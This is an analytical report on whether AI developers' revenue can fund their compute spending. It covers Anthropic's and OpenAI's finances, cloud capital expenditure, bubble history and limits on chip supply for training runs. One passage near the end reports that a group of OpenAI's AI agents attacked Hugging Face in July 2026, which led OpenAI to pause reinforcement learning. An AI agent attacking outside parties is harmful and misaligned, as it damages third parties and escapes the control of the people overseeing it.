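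Anthropic's cash gives it some protection. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a later total of $900.9 billion in compute commitments, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing added $79.4 billion and a private sale of shares to suppliers added $26 billion, bringing the total to about $237 billion.

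If Anthropic raised no more money from investors and its revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17 billion until the end of 2030, it would take in $289 billion over those 17 quarters. About $234 billion would remain after partner fees and marketing, if they took the same share of revenue as in early 2026. With its existing cash, Anthropic would have about $471 billion to meet commitments of $451.6 billion. That would leave about $20 billion for salaries and all other expenses over more than four years, which would be too little, but the shortfall would be small for a company with no new investment. If revenue fell by 25% and stayed there, Anthropic would be about $39 billion short before paying any staff.

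Anthropic's revenue could fall because its customers have committed to spend much less than it has. Kahn reports that in June 2026 they had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic had committed to spend at least $475 billion with cloud companies. The company is now offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts that they can't cancel. Until more customers sign them, the clauses that keep Anthropic's chips running through a loss of confidence could also bankrupt it. Lenders and suppliers would then take over the chips and might lease them to another developer.

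TechCentral.ie reports that critics question OpenAI's spending commitments because many are not binding. If funding fell, OpenAI could therefore cut its plans more easily than Anthropic. Its future runs would shrink sooner, and suppliers that had built in anticipation would bear more of the loss. OpenAI also depends more on new money than Anthropic does. The $133 billion it has raised since March 2026 would cover about ten quarters of losses at the latest rate. The money would last longer than that because some of the losses are share-based pay, which uses no cash, but it would run out sooner if losses grew.

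### Railways, fibre and chips

Investors who expected too much have funded useful infrastructure before. In Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, people bought shares in hundreds of proposed lines, and railway shares had lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. But by then Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway, much of which stayed in use for the next century.

Telecommunications companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s, when they laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Global Crossing, which had built a network across the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and new investors bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Equipment makers had lent customers the money to buy their products, much as Broadcom does now. Lucent, one of these lenders, lost hundreds of millions of dollars when its customer Winstar failed in 2001. Most of the fibre lay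 unused for years before it carried cheap broadband traffic.

Chips fit this pattern badly because they lose value whether or not anyone uses them. At the rate that Cottier and colleagues used to depreciate hardware, an idle chip would keep about 28% of its value after four years and 20% after five. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, it would keep about 20% after four years. A fibre or a railway embankment left unused for four years is still nearly as good as new. Cahn adds that the owner of the only track between two cities can charge as much as customers will pay, whereas data centres compete with one another and with newer chips.

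Buildings, power connections and cooling last much longer than chips, and the lease terms reflect this. Anthropic leases its TPUs for five years. At Lake Mariner, one of the data centres that Epoch AI examined, the first lease runs for ten years and the tenant can extend it to twenty. Of the nearly $50 billion that lenders committed to Anthropic's programme, about 31% was for data centres and the rest for chips. The comparison with railways therefore holds for less than a third of this money. Data centres may make up an even smaller share of total spending, because they have room for more chips than this debt will buy.

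AI has one advantage over the fibre that companies laid in the 1990s. Most of that fibre carried no traffic, but Anthropic says that its customers want more computation than it has. A bust would therefore have to come from capacity that suppliers are still building, or from customers cutting their use.

Cheap second-hand capacity would also help the surviving developers. If a wave of failures halved the rent on chips, the same budget would buy twice as much computation, equivalent to about five months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year.

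### When expectation is a sound basis for spending

Defenders of the boom reply that investors fund every long-term project in the expectation of future returns. A drug company spends for a decade on a medicine that may fail, and a mining company digs for years before it sells any ore. In their view, it is therefore no objection that AI developers' budgets depend on revenue they have yet to earn. The railway investors were right that people would travel by train, but lost money because they paid too much for the shares and built competing lines.

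The economist Hyman Minsky judged the soundness of financing by whether borrowers' income covers their debts. Some borrowers can pay both interest and principal from what they earn. Others can pay the interest but must find a new loan whenever an old one falls due. The most fragile, which he called Ponzi borrowers even where no fraud is involved, must borrow more to pay the interest. Long periods of prosperity make an economy fragile by drawing more borrowers into the last two groups.

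By this standard, Anthropic came close to the first group in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit, and the flat-sales calculation suggests it could stay close to that group until 2030. OpenAI can't pay its bills without new investors, but it has raised most of its money by selling shares, so it owes no interest on that money, and its shareholders would take the loss if the funding stopped. The companies that borrow to build data centres for developers are harder to classify, because their income is the rent that developers pay.

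Minsky's test doesn't account for how long the asset lasts. A five-year lease that repays the debt on the chips within its term is sound as long as the tenant pays. But lenders would be making a mistake if they counted on a chip earning the same rent in its eighth year as in its first, like owners who expect short-lived equipment to last as long as railway track.

A developer's valuation is also weaker evidence of its prospects when its suppliers are among the investors, because they may accept a high price if they expect to earn the money back in sales. In Anthropic's May round, $15 billion of the $65 billion came from cloud companies, according to the announcement published by the Singaporean state investor GIC, and chip makers such as Micron and Samsung invested too. In November, suppliers bought about a quarter of the new shares by value. Investors who had nothing to sell to Anthropic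 bought most of the rest, at a price they could compare with its published accounts.

A plan is also safer if it still works when the forecast is wrong. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI expects its revenue to rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. If its budgets assumed that increase and revenue only doubled, it would be $35 billion short and would have to raise the money from investors who had just seen it miss its target.

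## Whether AI revenue is catching up with AI spending

OpenAI has already missed a nearer-term target. It ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own outlook for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, now exceeds everything it spends on computation. Revenue should close in on spending within a few years if it is going to pay for larger runs, whereas if the sceptics are right, spending will stay far ahead until investors stop covering the difference.

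### Revenue and spending to December 2026

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because they come from its prospectus, where US rules require audited annual accounts. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (Financial Express, 2026) gives its revenue for 2023 to 2025, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) adds the latest quarters. The third-quarter results are unaudited (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

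OpenAI's revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. OpenAI publishes no accounts, and the figure comes from an unnamed person who gave Bloomberg the results OpenAI had shared with investors on a 10 November call. Revenue rose nearly 50% from the second quarter and nearly tripled from a year earlier, which implies about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and about $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The gross profit and margin that Sevilla and colleagues collected imply revenue of about $13 billion for all of 2025.

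Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta report their capital expenditure every quarter, but analysts' totals differ. For the third quarter of 2026, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion, while Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) gives over $210 billion. For the first nine months, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) gives $496.7 billion and Fitzgerald gives over $515 billion, probably because some counts include leased equipment. The Financial Times counted about $410 billion in spending by the four companies in 2025 and, after their first-quarter results, about $725 billion planned for 2026.

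Fitzgerald estimates that the companies' combined spending guidance rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July, then narrowed to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Bank of America estimates that capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

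The table also includes the two developers' commitments to buy compute. Anthropic's come from its prospectus, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

| Period | Measure | Amount | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic revenue | $41 million | Financial Express | Company filing, annual accounts |
| 2024 | Anthropic revenue | $386 million | Financial Express | Company filing, annual accounts |
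| 2025 | Anthropic revenue | $4.6 billion | Financial Express | Company filing, annual accounts |
| 2025 | OpenAI revenue | about $13 billion | Sevilla and colleagues | Calculated from press reports |
| Q3 2025 | Anthropic revenue | $1.4 billion | Nolan | Company filing |
| Q3 2025 | OpenAI revenue | about $3.4 billion | The Straits Times | Calculated from an unnamed source's growth rate |
| Q2 2026 | Anthropic revenue | $11.6 billion | Nolan | Company filing |
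| Q2 2026 | OpenAI revenue | about $6.7 billion | The Straits Times | Calculated from an unnamed source's growth rate |
| Q3 2026 | Anthropic revenue | $17.0 billion | Nolan | Company filing, unaudited |
| Q3 2026 | OpenAI revenue | $10 billion | The Straits Times | One unnamed source |
| November 2026 | OpenAI run rate | about $50 billion | Hindustan Times | Unnamed sources, company's own metric |
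| 2025 | Capital expenditure, four companies | about $410 billion | Financial Times | Company reports |
| Q3 2025 | Capital expenditure, four companies | $113 billion | Finance.ua | Company reports, relayed |
| Q3 2026 | Capital expenditure, four companies | $207 billion | Finance.ua | Company reports, relayed |
| 2026 | Capital expenditure, four companies | $720 billion to $740 billion | Fitzgerald | Company plans in October |
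| 2027 | Capital expenditure, largest cloud companies | up to $1,163 billion | LaC News24 | One bank's estimate, relayed |
| To December 2030 | Anthropic compute commitments | $447.5 billion | The Tribune | Company filing, partly conditional |
| To 2030 | OpenAI compute commitments | about $750 billion | Hindustan Times | Press report, partly not binding |

Multiplying quarterly revenue by four puts both developers' run rates on the same basis. Anthropic's rose from $5.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $68 billion a year later, and OpenAI's rose from about $14 billion to $40 billion.

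OpenAI's own run rate is a looser measure that adds a yearly projection of recent usage to revenue from active subscriptions. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that the company's recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion a year. OpenAI told investors that month that the figure was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The quarter's revenue fits the lower figure much better. At a pace of $70 billion a year, September would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving only $2.1 billion each for July and August, less than the monthly average in the second quarter.

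A run rate can also rest on a very short period. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the company's advertising business at $3 billion a year based on about $8 million in sales on a single day, Cyber Monday. Friar cautioned that it would take a while for this to become a steady rate.

### Growth rates and dollar amounts

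Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 5.6-fold, from about $4.8 billion to $27 billion, while the capital expenditure of the four large companies rose 1.8-fold, from $113 billion to $207 billion. Revenue rose from 4% to 13% of capital expenditure, so in relative terms it is catching up quickly. But the dollar gap widened from $108 billion a quarter to $180 billion.

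Both statements are true because the two sums started so far apart. The dollar gap narrows only if

revenue × its growth rate > spending × its growth rate

Spending is now 7.7 times revenue, so revenue has to grow at more than 7.7 times the percentage rate of spending for the gap to shrink. If capital expenditure rose another 83% over the next year, revenue would have to rise by about 640% to keep the gap from widening. Revenue rose by about 460% in the past year, so a repeat of both rates would widen the gap again, to more than $220 billion a quarter.

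If both growth rates continued, revenue would overtake capital expenditure in the summer of 2028. Each would then exceed $600 billion a quarter, an annual rate of about 8% of today's US GDP, which makes the extrapolation hard to believe. If revenue does catch up, the more likely reason is that spending levels off. If capital expenditure stayed at $207 billion a quarter, revenue would match it in 14 months at last year's growth rate, or in about three years if revenue only doubled each year.

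OpenAI's own accounts show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Adding the losses to revenue gives operating costs of about $16.8 billion and $20.9 billion. Revenue grew 49% and costs only 24%, yet the loss grew by $0.8 billion because costs started 2.5 times as high. (The Financial Times' figure of $13.5 billion for the quarterly loss includes share-based pay, which the lower figure probably leaves out.)

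At those rates, OpenAI's loss would peak at about $11 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and disappear around the autumn of 2027. That is unlikely given the November revenue run rate of $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter. This is 25% more than third-quarter revenue, but costs were growing about as fast. If costs rose another 24%, the fourth-quarter loss would be about $13.4 billion.

Anthropic's revenue has overtaken its compute spending. In the third quarter of 2025 the company earned $1.4 billion and spent about $2.1 billion on compute and infrastructure. A year later it earned $17 billion and spent $9.9 billion. In the latest quarter, however, compute costs grew faster than revenue, rising 78% from the second quarter while revenue rose 47%. The surplus of revenue over compute still widened, from $6.0 billion to $7.1 billion, but it would become a shortfall in the second quarter of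 2027 if both growth rates continued. They may not continue, since Anthropic's purchase of $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity inflated the third-quarter rise in compute costs, but the company expects to buy more of this capacity in the near term.

Contracts already signed give a rough idea of how much more revenue the developers need. Anthropic's $447.5 billion of commitments to December 2030 average about $105 billion a year, while its compute spending in the third quarter was running at $40 billion a year. To keep compute at its current 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need to earn an average of $180 billion a year, or 2.7 times its current run rate. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, so it could plausibly do that. But it will almost certainly sign more contracts, and EconoTimes notes that the stated total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute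 payments.

OpenAI's revenue is further behind its spending commitments. Those commitments total $750 billion, not all of it binding, or about $176 billion a year over the same period. That is 3.5 times its revenue run rate of $50 billion, which did not grow in October or November. To reach the $105 billion of revenue it expects for 2027, its run rate would have to almost quadruple during the year, to about $190 billion, if growth were steady.

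The four large companies have so far paid for most of their data centres with profits from older businesses such as advertising, retail and software, but that source is nearly exhausted. In the first nine months of 2026 their operations produced $498 billion of cash, 24% more than a year earlier, while their capital expenditure rose 93% to $496.7 billion. The cash left over fell from $144.3 billion to $1.3 billion. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in those months, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025.

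By the third quarter, capital expenditure exceeded operating cash at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Their combined free cash flow was about -$45 billion, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft, the only one of the four with cash left over, had $18.6 billion. Bank of America estimates a cash shortfall of about $163 billion for 2027. The companies will have to fund further growth in capital expenditure with new AI revenue, borrowing or share issues.

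### What the totals leave unclear

Comparing the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic with the capital expenditure of four much larger companies overstates the gap between AI revenue and AI spending. Amazon's capital expenditure includes warehouses, and Meta uses chips to choose which posts and advertisements its users see. Data centres also earn money for years after their owners pay for them, and much of that money comes from customers who never use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

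The capital expenditure total is also almost useless for estimating training budgets. Grok 4's training run cost an estimated $490 million, about a thousandth of what the four companies spent in 2025, and xAI is not one of them. Even a new cluster for such a run, at about $6.5 billion, would have been less than 2% of the total. Budgets for training runs could keep growing for some time after capital expenditure levelled off, if developers moved chips to training from other work.

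Cloud revenue is a broader measure of what the data centres earn. The ynet article *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* puts third-quarter cloud revenue at $30.7 billion for Google, up 102.6% on the year, and $33.2 billion for Microsoft's Azure, up 48%. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion. Together the three earned about $110 billion, some $39 billion more than a year earlier. That increase is larger than OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, though it includes revenue from ordinary computing and storage.

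Adding cloud revenue to the developers' revenue would count some of the money twice, because when a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for TPUs, the same dollar appears in both companies' revenue. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about $7.9 billion over the year, so its payments could account for up to a fifth of the $39 billion. Some of the money also comes from investors. Amazon and Google both hold shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). OpenAI's suppliers are in a weaker position than Anthropic's in this respect, because OpenAI's costs are twice its revenue and investors have to cover the difference.

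Some AI developers also buy outputs from one another's models for distillation, which means using them to train their own models. Anthropic is trying to limit the practice, but its prospectus does not disclose how much revenue comes from it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If a large share of Anthropic's revenue came from start-ups spending money they had raised, its sales would fall when investors lost confidence in those start-ups. Outsiders can't estimate that share from published figures.

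The two developers also count sales differently. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and treats the reseller's cut as a marketing cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. In the first half of 2026, all of Anthropic's partner fees and marketing came to about 19% of revenue. If the share was the same in the third quarter, even subtracting all of it would lower Anthropic's revenue only from $17 billion to about $13.8 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

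Totals for Anthropic's commitments are even less comparable with one another. In September, Reuters reported $518 billion, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. In October, MarketWatch added up individual contracts to as much as $807 billion, and a week later Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion. IBTimes UK warns against comparing the first two because they rest on different kinds of disclosure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives a much lower figure, $276.2 billion, for the minimum that Anthropic must pay its three main cloud suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity. That minimum excludes Broadcom's leases.

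### Whether customers earn a return

Customers will keep raising their spending on AI only if they benefit from it, and the evidence that they do is weaker than the sales figures. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating earnings, the same share as a year earlier. Yet among firms with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) rose from 27% to 40% over that year.

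The result counts against the view that revenue will pay for larger runs, but doesn't settle the question. The survey measured only whether firms saw any effect on earnings, so the 37% could be earning far more from AI than they did in 2025 without changing the figure. Firms also judge the effect for themselves, and a software team that finishes its work sooner may not affect earnings until the firm sells more or employs fewer people. Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold over roughly the same period, so a sceptic can fairly reply that customers are spending much more without clearer signs of a return, and that a firm under pressure to cut costs would look at that spending first.

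Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's own figures, that 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier, and that about 250 spent at least $10 million. More than half of the 11,900 now use both Anthropic's own applications and its platform for building applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, and using both would make it harder for them to leave.

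The net revenue retention of 900% implies that roughly 70% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from organisations that were already customers a year earlier, since total revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same period. Anthropic's growth therefore depends more on existing customers using far more each year than on finding new ones. These customers have had time to judge whether the product is worth its price, which supports the self-financing view. But many of them probably started with small trials, and ninefold annual growth from such a small base can't last long.

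Competition is also passing some of the benefit to customers. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Lower prices improve customers' returns but leave less money for training.

Few consumers pay for AI. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, subscribe. OpenAI is turning to advertising to earn money from the rest, but Google's experience suggests that this may be slow. According to Finance.ua, Google's management has acknowledged that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot still earn less from advertising than traditional search links.

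### Evidence that would favour either side

Anthropic must now publish results every quarter, which should resolve some of the uncertainty. The next two reports will include contracts that have only just begun. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which SpaceX expects to reach in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter, though that bill may already include some of this capacity. If Anthropic keeps the capacity after early 2027, when it can first cancel, and still makes an operating profit, revenue is paying for the expansion. If it cancels because sales are too low, the sceptics' case becomes stronger.

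OpenAI aims to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and would have to publish audited accounts first. These would show its losses including share-based pay, and how it counts sales through cloud partners. They might also show how much of the $750 billion is binding.

The most useful margin is the share of revenue left after all compute spending, including training. Anthropic does not report training separately, but this margin can be calculated without that figure. Anthropic kept 28% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 52% in the second and 42% in the third. That share has to pay for staff, other costs and the growth in the next year's compute bill. If it stayed above 40% while the long-term contracts came into force, that would favour the self-financing view. OpenAI's share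 is almost certainly lower, but nobody outside the company can calculate it without the accounts.

Free cash flow is a limited test of whether AI revenue is catching up with spending, because it depends partly on who buys the chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic generated about $3.45 billion of free cash flow in the first half of 2026, with only $482 million of capital expenditure. The company spent so little because its suppliers bought the chips. It now plans to buy some chips itself for data centres that others operate, so its cash flow could turn negative even if the business is doing well.

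Renewals will show whether customers think they are getting a return. Anthropic's retention rate is bound to fall from 900%, but a rate that settled at 200% or 300% would still roughly support the company's existing commitments, which need revenue to average 2.7 times its present run rate over four years. If the rate fell to near 100%, growth would have to come almost entirely from new customers. The number of customers who sign Anthropic's discounted multi-year contracts will also be informative.

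Loan terms are also evidence of whether lenders expect AI revenue to catch up with spending. The interest rate on Anthropic's convertible notes with Broadcom, for example, rises if Anthropic misses agreed revenue targets. Broadcom's guarantee on the newest chip financing could cost it up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), and Google and AMD also tie part of their funding for Anthropic to its use of their equipment. If lenders began to finance Anthropic's chips at similar interest rates without a supplier's guarantee, they would be relying on its customers to repay them. If suppliers had to guarantee a growing share of the debt, or lenders charged more interest even with a guarantee, that would be evidence for the sceptics.

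## Whether the largest runs can keep outgrowing the supply of chips

If AI revenue catches up with spending, developers will have the money for larger runs, but they will also need enough chips. The four views of what drives run budgets mostly treat money as the limit on run size. If chip supply is the limit instead, extra money from customers or investors raises the price of computation and does little to make runs larger.

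### One run's share of new computing power

The computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about five times a year. If both trends continue, one run's share of new computing power doubles every year, and the time until it needs all of it is:

years left = log(1 ÷ share today) ÷ log(growth of the run ÷ growth of supply)

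A run that uses 1% today would need everything in 6.6 years.

A starting share of 1% of the chip supply is realistic. Epoch AI estimates chip sales in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Its figures for the year to March 2024 total about 2.1 million, enough for 18 billion H100-hours if run continuously for a year. OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5 in May 2024. Estimates of the cluster size and run length imply that it used between 86 million and 400 million H100-hours, or 0.5% to 2% of that supply. Grok 4's estimated cost and chip rental prices imply about 240 million H100-hours, or 0.7% of what the chips sold in the year to September 2024 could supply.

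The date is sensitive to how fast the runs grow. The table uses the 90% interval for growth in training compute, a factor of four to six per year, and a starting share of 1%.

| Growth of the largest run per year | Growth of its share per year | Share after three years | Years until it needs all new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.6× | 4% | 9.8 |
| 5× | 2.0× | 8% | 6.6 |
| 6× | 2.4× | 14% | 5.3 |

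In practice the limit would come sooner, because a run does not last all year. A three-month run on every chip sold in the past year would use only a quarter of the chip-hours, and a share that starts at 1% reaches 25% in 4.6 years. Including older chips delays the limit by nine months, because with sales growing 2.5 times a year, all the chips ever sold amount to about 1.7 times the latest year's sales.

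The supply of chips could keep pace with the largest runs only if spending on chips grew as fast as run budgets, which is about 3.4-fold a year at the current rate of improvement in performance per dollar. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At that growth rate, they would be spending $2.8 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or 9% of US GDP, excluding buildings and power. Spending on chips has actually grown about 1.7-fold a year, an estimate that comes from dividing the 2.5-fold growth in computing power by the improvement in performance per dollar.

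The supply of chips has previously grown faster than the largest runs. Quarterly sales of computing power rose about sixfold in 2023. Nvidia sold an estimated 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of that year and 550,000 H100s and H200s, a later version, in the first quarter of 2024. But that growth started from a small base and slowed sharply afterwards. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Its data ended before Nvidia recorded any sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia has since reported $20 billion in Rubin sales for the quarter that ended in October 2026.

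Custom chips are also adding to supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents. All manufacturers together sold about 1.4 million in the same quarter of 2024.

### How much computing power the largest developers have

A run can outgrow the chip supply for some years if its developer takes a larger share of the world's chips, or if the run takes a larger share of the developer's:

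run's computing power = world's AI computing power × developer's share × run's share of the developer's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the share of the world's AI compute that the leading labs use. At the end of 2025, roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide if chips enter use one quarter after sale, or 12 million if they take two. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. Adding the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably still left the total below half.

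The two leading developers have been gaining share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, a 4.5-fold increase, while the world's total about tripled. The OpenAI estimate is based on the data-centre power the company disclosed, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.64 million for 2025. Anthropic went from about 209,000 to between 1.1 million and 1.3 million over the same period. Its 2025 figure is less certain because it is based on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity for investors.

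In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, or in just over three if the world's total grows only 2.6 times a year, as Epoch AI found it did in the year before November 2026. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the supply. A run growing 2.5 times a year takes two and a half years to grow tenfold, compared with 1.4 years at the old pace of about five times a year.

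A developer can also get chips by outbidding another developer. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its reported cloud bill for 2025. The deal moved computing capacity from xAI to Anthropic without adding to the world's supply. Money therefore still limits the size of one developer's run, because a developer that pays more can take chips from others, but higher spending can't get more chips for all developers at once in this way.

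### How developers divide their own chips

The last term in the identity depends on what else the developer wants to do. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing costs from press reports.

| Use of computation at OpenAI, 2024 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, research, synthetic data and unreleased models | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
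| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The $5 billion for all research and development includes $2 billion of research spending that Epoch AI inferred from reports of $1 billion a year for research compute. The reports said the cost was spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. The cost of serving users excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers made up about 27% of Anthropic's compute bill, close to OpenAI's share two years earlier, although Anthropic's figure excludes free users.

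While a single run lasts, it can use a much larger share of a company's compute than the average over the year suggests. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 200,000 H100s in mid-2024, based on the logarithmic midpoint between its totals at the end of 2023 and 2024. GPT-4.5's cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s was therefore between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's compute for three to five months.

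If a run already takes that much, its share of the developer's chips can double once or twice at most. Any growth beyond that has to come from an increase in the developer's total computing power. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, somewhat below the fivefold trend for training runs. It interprets OpenAI's forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027 as perhaps 12, up from 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI's electrical capacity would then grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. With more efficient chips, computing power would grow faster than that.

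### Whether the largest runs have already stopped growing

The compute used in the largest training runs may no longer be growing fivefold a year, since Grok 4's run was still the largest known a year after the model's release. On that trend, the largest run of November 2026 would have used about 4.3×10²⁷ FLOP, or 8.5 times as much as Grok 4. But there appear to be no published estimates for the closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI cautions that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

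A shortage of chips alone would not explain a pause in growth. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If a developer used all of it as efficiently as Epoch AI's estimates imply for Grok 4 (nearly 60% of peak speed), it could complete a run of 4.3×10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. At 25% of peak speed, which is more usual in such estimates, the run would take four and a half months. OpenAI would have about 6 million H100-equivalents by November, spread over many sites, if its computing power grew as Epoch AI expected. A three-month run on the trend would use between 16% and 37% of them, no larger a share than GPT-4.5 used in 2024.

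OpenAI also had the money for a run that kept up with the trend. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If costs grew 3.4-fold a year from Grok 4's, such a run would cost about $2.5 billion, or 5% of that spending.

If developers did stop enlarging their runs, the newer methods for training reasoning models are a more likely reason than a lack of chips or money. Alternatively, developers may have trained larger models without disclosing them, in which case outsiders' estimates would not include them.

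OpenAI is known to have delayed one large run to strengthen its controls, rather than for lack of money or chips. In July 2026 a group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. A delay of that length hardly affects the yearly growth rate, but longer ones would, and neither cheaper chips nor larger budgets would shorten them.

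### Reinforcement learning and users need the same chips

In pre-training, the model processes text that already exists, and the chips can work on thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own attempts at a task, one token at a time, before software can score them. Generating the attempts is the same computation as answering a user, which AI developers call inference.

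Inference uses chips differently because its speed often depends on how fast they can read memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. To write the next token, the rack must read all the parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. This takes 0.87 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, so the operator has the rack write one token for each of many users every time it reads them. The rack must also read the data it has stored for each user's conversation, which takes longer as the conversation grows.

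Epoch AI calculates that with questions of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the rack's arithmetic circuits become the bottleneck only above about 870 simultaneous users. Below that number, they sit idle part of the time while data arrives from memory. Real racks are slower than this idealised calculation assumes. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs and found that they reached about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed.

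Reinforcement learning gets fewer operations out of each chip-hour than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. If a developer splits its chip-hours equally between pre-training at 25% and reinforcement learning at 10%, its chips average 17.5%, and the run contains 30% fewer operations than a pre-training run of the same cost. The developer could then raise its budget by 40% and see no growth in training compute. A shift toward reinforcement learning could explain some of the apparent pause since Grok 4, in which case budgets have grown more than FLOP counts suggest.

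Users' demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by Google's traffic and an outside estimate for all providers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing more slowly, about 3.4-fold a year. It calls the comparison highly uncertain because total token counts don't show how large the models producing them are, and many of the new tokens may come from small, cheap models.

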